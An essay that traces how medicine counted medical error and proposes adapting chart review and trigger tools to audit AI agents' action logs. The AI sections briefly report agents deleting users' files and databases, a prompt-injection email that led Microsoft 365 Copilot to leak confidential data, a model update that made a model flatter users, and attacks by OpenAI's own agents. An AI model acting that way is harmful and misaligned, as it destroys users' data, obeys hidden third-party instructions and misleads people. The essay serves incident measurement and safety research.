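# How Medicine Measured Medical Error, and What It Offers for Counting Accidents by AI Agents

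## Medical error and the effort to count it

Medical error is a failure in the planning or delivery of a patient's care. Doctors have long known that treatment can injure people, but before the 1970s almost nobody had tried to count the injuries across many hospitals. Researchers then reviewed thousands of hospital records and found that competent, well-meaning staff were injuring more patients than the profession or the public had suspected. In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, a private American body that advised on health policy under a charter from Congress, estimated that preventable errors killed 44,000 to 98,000 people a year in US hospitals. Patient safety then became a public cause as well as a field of research.

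Carelessness explains little of medical error. In *Error in Medicine* (1994), an article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA), Lucian Leape described doctors, nurses and pharmacists as among the most careful professionals in society. He cited a study of an intensive care unit where each patient received an average of 178 "activities" a day and staff made 1.7 errors per patient per day, a success rate of about 99 percent. But 29 percent of the errors could have caused serious or fatal injury, or roughly one such error per patient every two days. W. Edwards Deming, an authority on industrial quality control, had pointed out to Leape that even a 99.9 percent success rate would mean two unsafe landings a day at Chicago's O'Hare airport.

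### The terms

*To Err is Human* (2000), the book form of the Institute of Medicine's 1999 report, supplies the working vocabulary. An error is the failure to complete a planned action as intended (an error of execution) or the use of a wrong plan to reach an aim (an error of planning). An adverse event is an injury caused by medical care rather than by the patient's disease. The Harvard researchers who settled on this term in the late 1980s wanted one that carried no blame, because many doctors assumed that an avoidable injury must be somebody's fault. An adverse event is preventable if an error caused it. A preventable adverse event is also negligent, in the legal sense, if the care fell below what one could reasonably expect of an average physician qualified to treat that patient. A near miss is an error that could have caused harm but did not.

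Allergy to an antibiotic separates these terms well. The first two cases below follow the Institute's own example, and the other two extend it.

| What happens | Error | Injury | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor correctly prescribes an antibiotic to a patient with no history of drug allergy, and the patient has an allergic reaction | No | Yes | Adverse event, not preventable |
| The patient's record notes an allergy, but the record is unavailable or nobody consults it, and the patient reacts | Yes | Yes | Preventable adverse event |
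| The record is at hand, the doctor ignores it as no reasonable colleague would, and the patient reacts | Yes | Yes | Preventable and negligent adverse event |
| Nobody consults the record, but a pharmacist spots the allergy and stops the order | Yes | No | Near miss |

In the first two cases, the patient suffers the same rash or collapse, and the cases differ only in the history of the prescription. Anyone counting preventable harm therefore has to find the injury and then judge how it came about.

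Researchers have not always used these definitions, and the choice of definition can greatly change a result. The Institute of Medicine described a study at one large teaching hospital that counted as an adverse event any situation in which staff made an inappropriate decision when an appropriate one was available. By that definition, 480 of 1,047 patients (45.8 percent) had at least one adverse event. The Harvard Medical Practice Study, a review of New York hospital records, counted only injuries that prolonged the stay or left a disability, and found a rate of 3.7 percent. The different definitions probably explain a good part of the gap. They do not explain all of it, because the teaching hospital's patients were in intensive care or on a surgical unit, and its researchers had more than the written record to work from. Leape's 1994 definition of error was also looser than the Institute's.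 It included any act that does not achieve its intended outcome, which, read literally, would include prescribing a well-chosen drug that fails to work.

### From malpractice to patient safety

The first large counts of medical injuries grew out of a dispute over malpractice lawsuits. In the 1970s a team led by Don Harper Mills read 20,684 records from 23 California hospitals, looking for injuries for which a jury might award damages. In 1985 American insurers raised malpractice premiums by 40 to 100 percent or more, and an obstetrician's yearly premium on Long Island rose from $68,000 to $100,000. Doctors called it a crisis, but nobody knew how many patients negligent care had injured or what share of them sued.

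Howard Hiatt, then dean of the Harvard School of Public Health, wanted to find out how often medical care injured patients. In an interview for Web of Stories, an archive of recorded life stories, he recalled that David Axelrod, New York's health commissioner and a former student of his, urged him to do the study in New York. The governor, Hiatt said, had asked Axelrod to propose legislation on the problem. The resulting paper, *Incidence of Adverse Events and Negligence in Hospitalized Patients* (Brennan, Leape and colleagues, 1991), therefore presented its count of injuries as part of a study of malpractice litigation.

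Lawsuits were a poor measure of negligence, so a hospital could have learned little about its safety from the claims against it. According to the Harvard School of Public Health's *Shining a light on medical errors*, the researchers found malpractice claims against innocent doctors, but an even larger problem was patients harmed by negligent care who never filed a claim.

The same work led Leape to the engineering literature on human error, and from there to the JAMA article. Leape argued that medicine followed a "perfectibility model", which assumed that properly trained and motivated staff would make no mistakes. Hospitals therefore relied on training staff and blaming those who made errors. When a nurse gave a drug to the wrong patient, hospitals usually urged the nurse to double-check. Few would ask whether an unusually heavy workload had distracted the nurse, or why the last person in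 the chain was the only safeguard. Leape thought that bar codes like those in supermarkets would probably do more good than urging nurses to be careful, and he wanted hospitals to look for the causes of error in how they organized work.

Leape also explained why such a careful profession had overlooked the problem. Hospital injuries happened one at a time in about 5,000 places, without the publicity of an airliner crash. Most errors did no harm, so each serious one seemed like an anomaly to the people involved. Doctors who admitted a mistake risked censure from colleagues and a lawsuit. Leape cited anesthesia as evidence that medicine could become safer. Its practitioners had worked on equipment and procedures as well as training, and estimated mortality had fallen in about a decade from between one in 10,000 and one in 20,000 to less than one in 200,000.

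### *To Err Is Human* and its recommendations

Leape then served on the Institute of Medicine committee, formed in June 1998, that wrote *To Err Is Human*. The committee set a minimum goal of 50 percent fewer errors within five years, though it had no baseline. The two large studies behind the report had counted injuries, not errors, and the Institute of Medicine conceded that nobody yet had a complete picture of how often errors occurred.

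To reach the goal, the Institute of Medicine proposed action at four levels:

- Congress would create a Center for Patient Safety inside the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a federal research agency. The center would set national goals, fund research and report on progress every year. It would start with $30 to $35 million a year and grow to at least $100 million, about 1 percent of what preventable adverse events cost in health care.
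- States would collect standardized, mandatory reports of adverse events that led to death or serious harm, from hospitals first and later from other providers. Separate voluntary and confidential systems would gather a much broader set of errors, and Congress would extend legal protection to data that hospitals used only to improve safety.
- Regulators, accreditors and purchasers would press hospitals to run real safety programs. Licensing bodies would re-examine doctors and nurses periodically, and the Food and Drug Administration would make companies test new drug names for confusion with existing ones.
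- Hospitals would give executives defined responsibility for safety, let staff report errors without punishment and adopt medication practices that had already proved themselves.

The committee wanted the mandatory and voluntary systems run separately because mandatory reports hold a hospital to account for a particular death or injury, while voluntary reports are meant to expose weak points before anyone gets hurt. It still expected individuals to be vigilant and answer for what they did, but it wanted organizations to face enough outside pressure that errors would have serious consequences for them.

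According to AHRQ PSNet's *To Err Is Human* (2016), a note on the agency's patient safety website, critics faulted the report of the same name for focusing too much on medication errors and computerized ordering and too little on other hazards. They also faulted its limited treatment of malpractice. The report's data came from research on malpractice.

### The institutions that followed

The federal government responded quickly. A later brief from the Institute of Medicine lists an executive order from the Clinton administration, a series of congressional hearings and, in December 2000, $50 million for AHRQ to work on medical errors. AHRQ commissioned a list of "never events" that states could use as a basis for mandatory reporting. The Leapfrog Group, an association of large health care purchasers, began to favor hospitals with computerized prescribing and specialist-staffed intensive care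 units. Congress never set up the nationwide mandatory reporting system. In *Five Years After To Err Is Human*, Leape and Berwick (2005) called progress slow but credited the report with turning attention to systems and bringing many new groups into the work.

Britain created a National Patient Safety Agency in 2001, which ran a national system for reporting incidents. When ministers closed the agency in 2012, the system passed to NHS England, which runs England's health service. England has also had a national safety investigator since 2017, now called the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which examines selected cases without assigning blame. In 1994, Leape had rejected the idea of a national board that would investigate every hospital accident as neither practical nor necessary. The World Health Organization launched a World Alliance for Patient Safety in 2004, and its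 member states adopted a ten-year global action plan in 2021.

The American part of this structure is now much weaker. In March 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., announced a plan to fold AHRQ into a new Office of Strategy. Congress rejected the plan, as Roll Call's *Nobody answers* (2026) reported, though the administration's 2027 budget request would still cut the agency's funding by a third. Congress appropriated $345 million for fiscal 2026, but AHRQ had spent less than $15 million on grants, according to CBS News' *Trump administration has quietly throttled an agency* (2026). CBS also reported that the agency had issued no new grants in over a year, that on July 15, 2026 it told researchers it was halting at least 104 existing ones, and that its staff had fallen from about 300 to 74. A department spokesperson replied that AHRQ had not terminated the grants but declined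 to continue their funding, and that it was strengthening its grants process.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, reviewed the previous year's AHRQ funding. In its decision *Department of Health and Human Services* of October 7, 2026, it concluded that the department had broken the Impoundment Control Act by withholding AHRQ funds without sending Congress the required message. The safety work formally continues, as AHRQ's *Organization chart* (2026), dated April, still lists a Center for Quality Improvement and Patient Safety, the closest equivalent to the center that the 1999 committee asked for.

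The British government planned to abolish HSSIB, which is independent, and hand its work to the Care Quality Commission, the regulator that inspects hospitals in England. Ministers dropped the plan in October 2026, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Proposals to transfer the Health Services Safety Investigations Body functions* (2026). The Department of Health and Social Care's *Health Bill* (2026), a fact sheet revised the same week, confirms that HSSIB keeps its present legal status. The bill still included the abolition of NHS England when it reached the House of Lords, according to Weightmans' *Health Bill 2026* (2026), a law firm's commentary from November.

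### AI agents and the case for comparison

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task through a series of actions, such as running code or sending messages. An agent asked to repair a program may take dozens of steps, including reading files, editing them, running tests and installing the result. The surrounding software can store these steps in an action log, which records the agent's instructions, its outputs, its tool calls (requests to other programs, such as a database) and the results. An AI incident is an event in which the use of an AI system directly or indirectly causes harm.

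Like "adverse event", this last term requires harm but not error. It also covers deliberate harm, such as a criminal using AI to defraud someone, which the medical studies were not about. The comparison with medicine is better suited to harm that an agent causes while doing legitimate work. Coding agents, for instance, have deleted files and databases that their users meant to keep.

The allergy cases apply fairly well to AI agents. Suppose a user asks an agent to free up space on a server, and the agent deletes a folder of customer records. If nothing on the server marked the folder as needed, the loss resembles a first allergic reaction. If the project had written instructions to keep the folder and the agent never opened them, the loss is closer to the allergy that nobody looked up. If a colleague cancels the command in time, the same error is a near miss. Someone could dispute the first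 comparison by arguing that a well-designed agent would have asked before deleting anything. Reviewers of hospital records face similar disputes.

There is no agreed count of accidents by AI agents. Companies disclose some and users publicize others, but nobody can compare them with the number of tasks that agents complete without trouble. Medicine was in a similar position in 1985, when debate about medical error relied almost entirely on lawsuits and newspaper cases.

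Software can log an AI agent's actions automatically, whereas a hospital chart contains what a busy clinician chose to write down. Automatic logs ought to make it easier to settle many arguments about what happened, provided that the operator keeps them and the harm is visible in them. A log will show that an agent deleted a folder, but it may not show a loss that a customer suffers three weeks later.

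A model also runs in many copies at once, and every copy has the same flaws. Two nurses on different wards make mistakes more or less independently, but a single bad update to a model could cause the same accident at hundreds of companies in a day. Statistical methods that treat each case as independent may then give misleadingly precise estimates. If a new model replaced the old one this week, an accident rate measured last month may also be a poor estimate of the new model's rate.

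## Finding harm by reading patient records

The Harvard researchers used chart review, in which trained reviewers read a sample of hospital charts and count the adverse events. A chart holds a patient's examinations, orders and test results. Later studies have mostly kept the Harvard team's two stages. Reviewers first screen every record quickly for signs of trouble, and a doctor then judges the ones that look suspicious.

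### The Harvard Medical Practice Study

Brennan and colleagues wanted a rate for all of New York State, where nonfederal acute care hospitals discharged 2,671,863 nonpsychiatric patients in 1984. They randomly selected 51 hospitals, then randomly selected 31,429 records from those hospitals. They weighted each record by the number of discharges it represented, so that heavily sampled groups would not distort the total. The California researchers of the 1970s had reported a somewhat higher rate, 4.6 percent, but they used a convenience sample, which could not support a statewide estimate.

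Trained nurses and medical-records analysts screened 30,195 of the records against a list of criteria associated with injury. About one in four (7,817) met the criteria and went to the doctors, most of them board-certified internists or surgeons. The doctors reviewed 7,743 of these, so the published results cover 30,121 records, including the 22,378 that did not meet the screening criteria.

Two doctors independently read each flagged record and rated, from 0 to 6, how confident they were that medical care, rather than the patient's disease, had caused an injury. A doctor who gave a score above 1 also rated the resulting disability and then judged whether the care had been negligent. Specialists were available for advice. If the two doctors disagreed about whether an adverse event had occurred, a supervising physician reviewed the record separately and made the final decision. An event counted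 only if the average confidence score was at least 4, meaning that medical care more likely than not caused the injury, and if the injury prolonged the hospital stay or left the patient with a disability at discharge.

The researchers needed another rule because an injury can happen during one visit and be discovered during another. In one of their examples, doctors performing an abortion perforated the patient's uterus and tore her colon without noticing. They sent her home in severe pain, and an hour later she came to an emergency room with signs of internal bleeding. A reviewer who read only the record of the first visit might find no injury.

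Brennan and colleagues therefore assigned each injury to the hospital stay in which it was discovered, even if earlier care had caused it. They left out injuries that the sampled stay caused but that were discovered only after discharge. Injuries from earlier care made up for the ones left out, and no injury could count twice. This rule removed 145 of the 1,278 adverse events the doctors had identified. Of the 1,133 that remained, 319 came from an earlier hospital stay and 167 from outpatient care.

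The adverse event rate was 3.7 percent of admissions, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 3.2 to 4.2. Because of the discovery rule, this is the rate at which hospitals found injuries, including many that had happened elsewhere. The study's weighted totals give a rate of about 2.1 percent of admissions for injuries that happened and were found during the same stay.

Of the adverse events, 56.8 percent were minor, with the patient recovering within a month. Another 2.6 percent caused severe permanent disability, and 13.6 percent led to death. The reviewers attributed 27.6 percent of the events to negligence, equivalent to 1.0 percent of admissions. Negligence was more common in fatal events (51.3 percent) than in minor ones (22.2 percent).

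The rate also varied by specialty, from 0.6 percent in newborn care to 16.1 percent in vascular surgery, but the share due to negligence did not differ significantly between specialties. Brennan and colleagues concluded that surgeons in the most frequently sued specialties were treating riskier cases and were no less competent than other doctors.

### Checking the Harvard count

If a screener overlooked the warning signs in a patient's record, no doctor would review that record for injuries. To see how often this happened, supervisors rescreened 1 percent of all records without seeing the first screener's answers. If the supervisors were right, the original screening caught 89 percent of the records it should have flagged. If the missed records contained injuries as often as the flagged ones did, perfect screening would have raised the measured injury rate from 3.7 to about 4.2 percent. The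 check could not reveal injuries that left no warning sign in the record.

Missing records were a more worrying problem, because a hospital might lose or withhold the chart of a patient it had harmed. Several months after the first review, the researchers asked the hospitals to look again. Follow-up visits to six hospitals recovered 154 of their 326 missing records, and the adverse event rate in these was 2.5 percent, lower than in the main sample. This is evidence against wholesale concealment, but more than half of those hospitals' missing records were never found.

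The doctors agreed reasonably well on whether an adverse event had occurred but much less well on whether it involved negligence, a problem that affects every study of this kind.

### Utah and Colorado

The New York results came from one state during a malpractice crisis in 1984, and might not have held elsewhere. *Incidence and Types of Adverse Events and Negligent Care in Utah and Colorado* (Thomas, Studdert and colleagues, 2000) repeated the record review with 15,000 discharges from 1992. Nurses checked each record for 18 criteria, and a single doctor reviewed any record that met at least one. The companion paper, *Negligent Care and Malpractice Claiming Behavior in Utah and Colorado* (Studdert, Thomas and colleagues, 2000), reports that the definition of harm and the confidence threshold were the same as in New York, and that reviewers located and read 14,700 of the records.

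The adverse event rate was 2.9 percent in each state. Reviewers attributed 32.6 percent of the events in Utah and 27.4 percent of those in Colorado to negligence, close to the New York figure. Operations accounted for 44.9 percent of all events, and drugs were the leading cause of the rest. The clearest difference from New York was in deaths, which followed 6.6 percent of adverse events, about half the New York share. This matters for any national estimate of deaths.

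*To Err Is Human* reverses the two rates in the opening summary of the Institute of Medicine's chapter on these studies, giving 2.9 percent for New York and 3.7 percent for Utah and Colorado. The main text gives them correctly.

The same set of records can produce different totals. Studdert and colleagues reported 587 adverse events in the Utah and Colorado sample, while *Costs of medical injuries in Utah and Colorado* (Thomas, Studdert and colleagues, 1999) reported 459 from almost the same number of discharges. Different rules about which events to include may explain the gap.

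### Searching with triggers

The Harvard method takes too much of doctors' time to suit a hospital that wants a new figure every month. A quicker method is to search for triggers, which are signs in the record that prompt a closer look for harm. For example, an order for naloxone, which reverses the effects of narcotics, suggests that a patient may have received too much morphine.

The idea dates from 1974, and David Classen, a physician in Utah, later automated it. The Institute of Medicine described a study in which his team identified 731 injuries from drugs among 36,653 hospital patients. Staff had reported 92 of the injuries, and computer searches for signs such as antidote use and high drug levels in the blood found the rest.

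The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), a US nonprofit, extended the method to all kinds of harm in 2003. Its manual, Griffin and Resar's *IHI Global Trigger Tool for Measuring Adverse Events* (2009), lists triggers in six groups. Reviewers check every record for the general and medication triggers, and check for the surgery, intensive care, childbirth and emergency care triggers where they apply. The triggers include a blood transfusion, a fall, an unplanned return to the operating room and readmission within 30 days.

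The procedure runs as follows:

1. The hospital draws 10 records at random every two weeks from adult patients who stayed at least 24 hours, leaving out psychiatric and rehabilitation patients.
2. Two reviewers, usually nurses, each search every record independently. They do not read it from front to back. They start with the discharge codes and summary, then go through the drugs given, the laboratory results and the other sections most likely to contain a trigger.
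3. When a reviewer finds a trigger, he or she reads the surrounding notes for evidence of injury. A blood-clotting test (INR) above 6, for instance, shows that the patient's blood is clotting too slowly. It counts as harm only if the patient also suffered something like bleeding.
4. The two reviewers compare results and agree on a list of events. A doctor, who normally does not read the records, questions them about the list and makes the final decision.

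Each reviewer has at most 20 minutes per record. The limit was set because reviewers in early tests tended to choose short, easy charts, which would have biased the sample toward patients with brief stays. Reviewers will therefore miss some events in long records. The tool is meant to track one hospital's rate over time, and Griffin and Resar say it is not meant to find every event. They advise against drawing conclusions before a hospital has at least 12 data points, because samples of 10 records vary so much.

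In this tool, harm means an unintended physical injury that medical care caused or helped to cause, and that led to extra monitoring, treatment or time in hospital, or to death. Reviewers sort injuries by severity, from temporary harm that needed some intervention (category E) to death (category I). They leave out psychological harm and, as far as possible, harm from care that a patient should have received and did not. For example, they count a stroke from bleeding in the brain in a patient on a blood thinner, but not a stroke that happened because nobody treated the patient's high blood pressure. Reviewers also do not try to decide whether an event was preventable. Griffin and Resar reasoned that medicine keeps learning to prevent more injuries, so the meaning of a count of preventable ones would change from year to year.

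### Three methods on the same records

Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011), in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, compared the tool with two methods that American hospitals commonly used: voluntary reporting by staff, and the Patient Safety Indicators, which use billing codes to flag probable complications. They applied all three to 795 adult admissions from October 2004 at three large hospitals with well-established safety programs.

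At least one adverse event occurred in 33.2 percent of the admissions. Of the 393 events, the Global Trigger Tool found 354, the Patient Safety Indicators 35 and voluntary reporting 4. These counts add up to exactly 393, so either no two methods found the same event or the researchers credited each event to only one method. All three methods were measured against this total, and the trigger tool supplied 90 percent of it, so the comparison was bound to favor that tool.

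A check at one of the hospitals is more convincing. A separate team reviewed the patients' complete records, including their longer medical histories. Measured against that review, the trigger tool identified 94.9 percent of the patients who had suffered an adverse event, the Patient Safety Indicators identified 5.8 percent, and the hospital's reporting system identified none. All the researchers had ties to IHI, which developed the tool and paid for part of the study, but a modest bias in the tool's favor would not explain so large a difference.

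Classen's rate is similar to those in other trigger-based research. *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool* cites a 2016 review that put the rate for general hospitals at 30 to 35 percent of admissions.

### Massachusetts in 2018

Bates, Levine and colleagues (2023) sought to update the Harvard findings in *The Safety of Inpatient Health Care*. They randomly sampled 2,809 admissions from 2018 at 11 Massachusetts hospitals. Nurses used triggers and their own reading of the records to identify possible adverse events, and doctors then confirmed or rejected them.

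They found 978 adverse events, with at least one in 23.6 percent of admissions. Drugs caused 39.0 percent of the events and surgery or other procedures 30.4 percent. Events linked to nursing care, such as falls and pressure ulcers, made up 15.0 percent, and infections 11.9 percent. About a third of the events (316) were serious or worse, where "serious" means that the patient needed substantial treatment or took longer to recover. The doctors judged 222 events, or 22.7 percent, to be preventable. Seven patients died from adverse events, and the doctors considered one of those deaths preventable.

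The overall rate has some outside support. Fierce Healthcare, a trade news site, compared it with a 2022 report by the federal health department's inspector general, which found harm in a quarter of Medicare patients hospitalized in October 2018. The report's reviewers thought 43 percent of that harm was likely preventable, nearly double the Massachusetts share.

The table sets the four studies side by side. The preventable shares for the first two are those that the Institute of Medicine reported.

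| Study | Records | Injuries that counted | Admissions with an adverse event | Events judged preventable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brennan and colleagues | 30,121, New York, 1984 | Those that prolonged the stay or left a disability at discharge | 3.7% | 58% |
| Thomas and colleagues | 14,700, Utah and Colorado, 1992 | Same as New York | 2.9% | 53% |
| Classen and colleagues | 795, three US hospitals, 2004 | Those that required extra monitoring, treatment or hospitalization, or caused death | 33.2% | Not judged |
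| Bates and colleagues | 2,809, 11 Massachusetts hospitals, 2018 | Same as Classen | 23.6% | 22.7% |

### Why the rate rose from 3.7 to 23.6 percent

The sixfold rise in the rate between 1984 and 2018 doesn't show that hospital care became six times more dangerous, because the two studies measured different things. The largest identifiable difference is how severe an injury had to be to count.

Suppose a patient receives too much morphine after an operation and becomes hard to wake. A nurse gives naloxone, and the patient recovers within the hour and goes home on the planned day. Bates and colleagues would count this as an adverse event because the patient needed extra treatment, but the Harvard reviewers would not, because the overdose neither lengthened the stay nor left a disability.

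Injuries of this sort are common. In Classen's study, 227 of the 393 events fell into category E, the mildest the tool records, and most of those would probably have failed the Harvard test. Two-thirds of the drug injuries were in that category. This may be why drugs caused 39 percent of the events in Massachusetts but only 19 percent in New York.

The Massachusetts figures allow a rough estimate of how much the threshold matters. There were 316 serious events, or 11.2 per 100 admissions, so at most 11.2 percent of patients had one. Counting only serious events would reduce the gap with New York from sixfold to threefold or less, though "serious" does not exactly match the Harvard standard.

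Older studies show the same effect within a single group of patients. In one described by the Institute of Medicine, 36 percent of 815 consecutive patients on the general medical service of a university hospital had an illness that came from a test, a treatment or some other harmful occurrence in care. Only 9 percent of all the patients had one that threatened life or caused considerable disability, and the researchers thought it had contributed to death in a further 2 percent. The teaching-hospital study that reported adverse events in 45.8 percent of patients found serious ones in 17.7 percent.

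The difference in timing rules, by contrast, makes the gap smaller. As the review newsletter NEJM Journal Watch pointed out, Bates and colleagues counted only events that happened in the hospital, whereas the Harvard total included injuries from outpatient care that led to an admission. Without injuries from earlier care, the New York rate would be the 2.1 percent calculated above.

The records had also changed. In 1984, screeners worked from paper files. By 2018, hospitals had electronic records and tracked some kinds of harm, especially infections, far more closely. Journal Watch concluded that reviewers find more errors when errors are easier to look for. Nobody has measured how much of the increase comes from better records. The Harvard screening check implied that the New York rate would have been about 4.2 percent if screeners had flagged every record they should have. This suggests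 that careless screening was not the main reason for the low New York figure, but the check could not detect harm that was missing from the paper charts.

Finally, the patients and hospitals differed. Classen and colleagues noted that American hospital patients had become sicker since the 1980s, and sicker patients undergo more treatments that can go wrong. The Harvard sample represented an entire state and included newborns, who had very few injuries. The Massachusetts sample came from 11 hospitals, and according to Agarwala's *Summary of "The Safety of Inpatient Health Care"* (2023), rates were 40 percent higher at the larger ones than at the smaller ones.

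The mix of specialties is unlikely to explain most of the gap. In *Is detection of adverse events affected by record review methodology?*, two teams at a Swedish hospital reviewed the same 350 orthopedic admissions from 2009, one with the Harvard method and the other with the Global Trigger Tool. Together they found adverse events in 30.0 percent of the records, compared with the New York rate of 4.1 percent for orthopedic patients.

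Rates vary widely even among studies that all use triggers. Eggenschwiler, Rutjes and colleagues (2022), in *Variation in detected adverse events using trigger tools*, did a meta-analysis to find out whether the studies' design and quality could explain the spread.

The same two studies can also be used to suggest that care improved, but that comparison is no sounder than the one showing a sixfold deterioration, because the definitions still do not match. If 58 percent of the New York events were preventable, preventable injuries occurred in roughly 2.1 percent of admissions in 1984. In Massachusetts, 1.0 percent of admissions involved a preventable event that was serious or worse. Comparing these rates makes it look as if hospitals became twice as safe. To measure a real change, reviewers would have to apply one definition and one method to both years.

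### What chart review cannot see

Reviewers can count an injury only if someone wrote down enough to reveal it. Classen and colleagues thought the true rate was probably higher than their 33.2 percent, because researchers who watch care as it happens consistently find more adverse events than those who read the records afterwards. The study of 815 patients drew on staff reports as well as records, which may be another reason for its high rate.

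Some kinds of harm are especially likely to go unrecorded. For example, if a doctor never considers the right diagnosis, the chart may look like a sensible account of treating the wrong disease. Bates and colleagues found only 10 cases in which faulty clinical reasoning led to an adverse event, a number that Journal Watch called "surely an underestimate".

Harm that appears after discharge is also easy to miss. The Harvard discovery rule compensates for this in a statewide total, but only if the patient later returns to some hospital and the staff there recognize the injury. A patient who recovers slowly at home, or dies there, may never be counted. The severity ratings have a similar weakness, because the reviewers usually lacked complete follow-up and had to estimate from the chart how long a disability would last. Brennan and colleagues acknowledged that their results revealed little about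 care in doctors' offices.

Charts also don't provide a count of errors, because most mistakes injure nobody and staff have little reason to record them. The Harvard team counted injuries caused by negligence, not negligent acts that caused no injury, so the total amount of negligent care could be much larger than their figures suggest.

Malpractice claims provide a small test of what patient records leave out. In the Utah and Colorado sample, Studdert and colleagues matched 18 patients to claims for compensation. The reviewers had found no adverse event in 10 of those cases, and in 8 of the 10 the nurse had not flagged the record. Studdert and colleagues took this as evidence that many people claim without having suffered negligence. That may be right, but the reviewers would also have found no adverse event if a patient had a genuine injury that nobody wrote down.

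Electronic records let hospitals search far more charts. CRICO, the malpractice insurer behind the Massachusetts study, quoted an interview in *Adverse Events Reported in One Quarter of Inpatient Admissions* in which Bates said that hospitals can now use electronic tools to measure harm for all patients. Hospitals would no longer have to rely on small samples, but the software would still miss any injury that left no trace in the record.

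## Auditing the action logs of AI agents

The nearest equivalent of chart review for AI agents is an audit of their action logs. An auditor would collect many sessions (a session is everything an agent does between receiving a task and stopping), search them for signs of harm and read the suspicious ones closely. An audit can find only what the companies that run the agents chose to keep in their logs.

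### What an investigator needs

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) started with the possible causes of an incident and worked out which records would reveal each one. They borrowed the approach from aviation and other hazardous industries, where investigators trace an accident back from one person's mistake to the practices of the whole organization. They divided the causes of agent incidents into three groups.

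System factors are features of the agent that stay the same wherever people use it. They include its training data, training methods, system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and scaffolding (the ordinary code that carries text between the model, the user and the tools). A flaw in any of these can cause a whole class of incidents. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made one of its models flatter users excessively. OpenAI suspected that several changes had together caused the problem, though each had looked beneficial by itself.

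Contextual factors are the circumstances of a particular session: the task, the tools and the information available. A customer service agent might give good advice when it can look up a customer's orders, but only generic advice when the order system rejects its requests. Another example is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in an email or web page and the agent follows them.

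Cognitive errors are mistakes visible in what the agent wrote or did. Ezell and colleagues sort them into failures of observation, understanding, decision-making and execution, without assuming that an agent thinks like a person. Their example is a coding agent that adds payments to a website. It might overlook code that already does part of the job, fail to realize that the site must bill subscribers repeatedly, build its own card form when a safer one is available, or leave out the code that handles errors.

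One accident can involve all three groups. The agent that deleted a folder of customer records had not opened the project's written instructions, which is a failure of observation. The context also contributed if the user had given the agent permission to delete things it had no reason to touch, and the scaffolding contributed if it carried out deletions without asking for confirmation. The user could fix the permissions, but only the developer could change the scaffolding.

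To tell these causes apart, investigators need three kinds of record.

| Record | What it contains | What it helps to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Action logs | Prompts, web pages and other material the model received, its written reasoning, its tool calls and their results, the scaffolding's inputs and outputs, timestamps | All three groups of causes |
| System documentation and access | Training methods, a log of changes, the exact version and settings, and in serious cases access to the model itself | Mainly system factors; the version, settings and access also allow investigators to rerun the incident |
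| Tool information | Versions, permissions, errors, and the state of the tool before and after the agent used it | Contextual factors |

Without these records, even a well-publicized case is hard to explain. Security researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public account whether the model mistook the hidden instructions for its user's or recognized them as malicious and followed them anyway.

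### Flagged and unflagged sessions

An audit of logs could follow the two stages of the Harvard study. Software would first check every session for triggers. Four seem useful: the agent deleted data, it kept retrying an action after the system denied permission, the user complained, or somebody later reversed the agent's work, for instance by restoring a backup. Of these, a reversal is most like an order for an antidote. None of the four proves harm. Coding agents, for example, routinely delete temporary files.

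Experts would then read a random sample of the flagged sessions and another of the unflagged ones. The Harvard doctors read only flagged records, so they could not find injuries that had left no warning sign.

The following numbers are hypothetical. A company has logs of 1,000,000 sessions, and its triggers flag 20,000 of them.

| | Flagged sessions | Unflagged sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 20,000 | 980,000 |
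| Read by experts | 400 | 2,000 |
| Found to contain harm | 40 | 2 |
| Rate of harm in the sample | 10% | 0.1% |
| Estimated harmful sessions | 2,000 | 980 |

The estimated total is 2,980 harmful sessions, or about 3 per 1,000. About a third of them, 980, are among the sessions that the triggers did not flag, so a company that read only flagged sessions would miss them. Harm is a hundred times rarer in unflagged sessions than in flagged ones, but there are 49 times as many unflagged sessions.

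However, the estimate of 980 depends on just two harmful sessions. Each unflagged session that the experts read represents 490 sessions, so finding one harmful session would have given an estimate of 490, and finding three would have given 1,470. A standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 120 to 3,500. If the flagged group contains 2,000 harmful sessions, the unflagged share of all harm could be anywhere from 6 to 64 percent. Even finding no harm in the 2,000 unflagged sessions would have been compatible with up to 1,470 harmful ones, by a common rule of thumb that sets the upper limit on the rate at three divided by the number of cases read. The estimate for the flagged group is much more precise, with an interval of roughly 1,450 to 2,670.

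Reading more sessions narrows the range slowly. If experts read 20,000 unflagged sessions and found harm in 20, the interval would be about 600 to 1,500. The Global Trigger Tool limits the review of a hospital record to 20 minutes. At 20 minutes per session, one person would need more than 6,600 hours to read the sample. The auditor could use the time better by dividing the unflagged sessions by risk, having experts read more of those in which the agent could delete data or spend money, and weighting the results as the Harvard team weighted its records. The sample should also cover many customers and weeks, because the intervals above assume that sessions are independent, but copies of one model share the same flaws.

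The confidence interval also assumes that the experts judge every session correctly. If they wrongly saw harm in one harmless session per thousand, they would make about two false finds in the unflagged sample, enough to produce the whole estimate of 980. A second expert should therefore check every find, although the two will sometimes disagree. If the experts miss real harm, the estimate will be too low.

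Real incidents suggest which accidents the triggers might miss. Researchers at Texas A&M University built 108 tests from reported agent incidents, according to a Japanese news summary, HeadTopics' *本番DB削除、単位違いの送金……AIエージェントの“やらかし”108件の再現性をテスト*. In the 62 tests without an attacker, the agents fell into ordinary traps, such as a live database that the test system also used, or a payment amount in a different unit. Deleting the live database would probably set off the deletion trigger. A payment of the wrong amount deletes nothing and needs no retry, so a trigger would catch it only if somebody complained or reversed the payment.

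### Language models as first readers

Experts cannot read logs as fast as agents produce them. In *Scoop*, Mills (2026) reported for the news site Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents in September 2026. After a series of attacks by its own agents that summer, OpenAI used AI to help sort through more than 7 billion logs, according to SC Media. A language model, an AI system that reads and writes text, is an obvious candidate to read the logs first.

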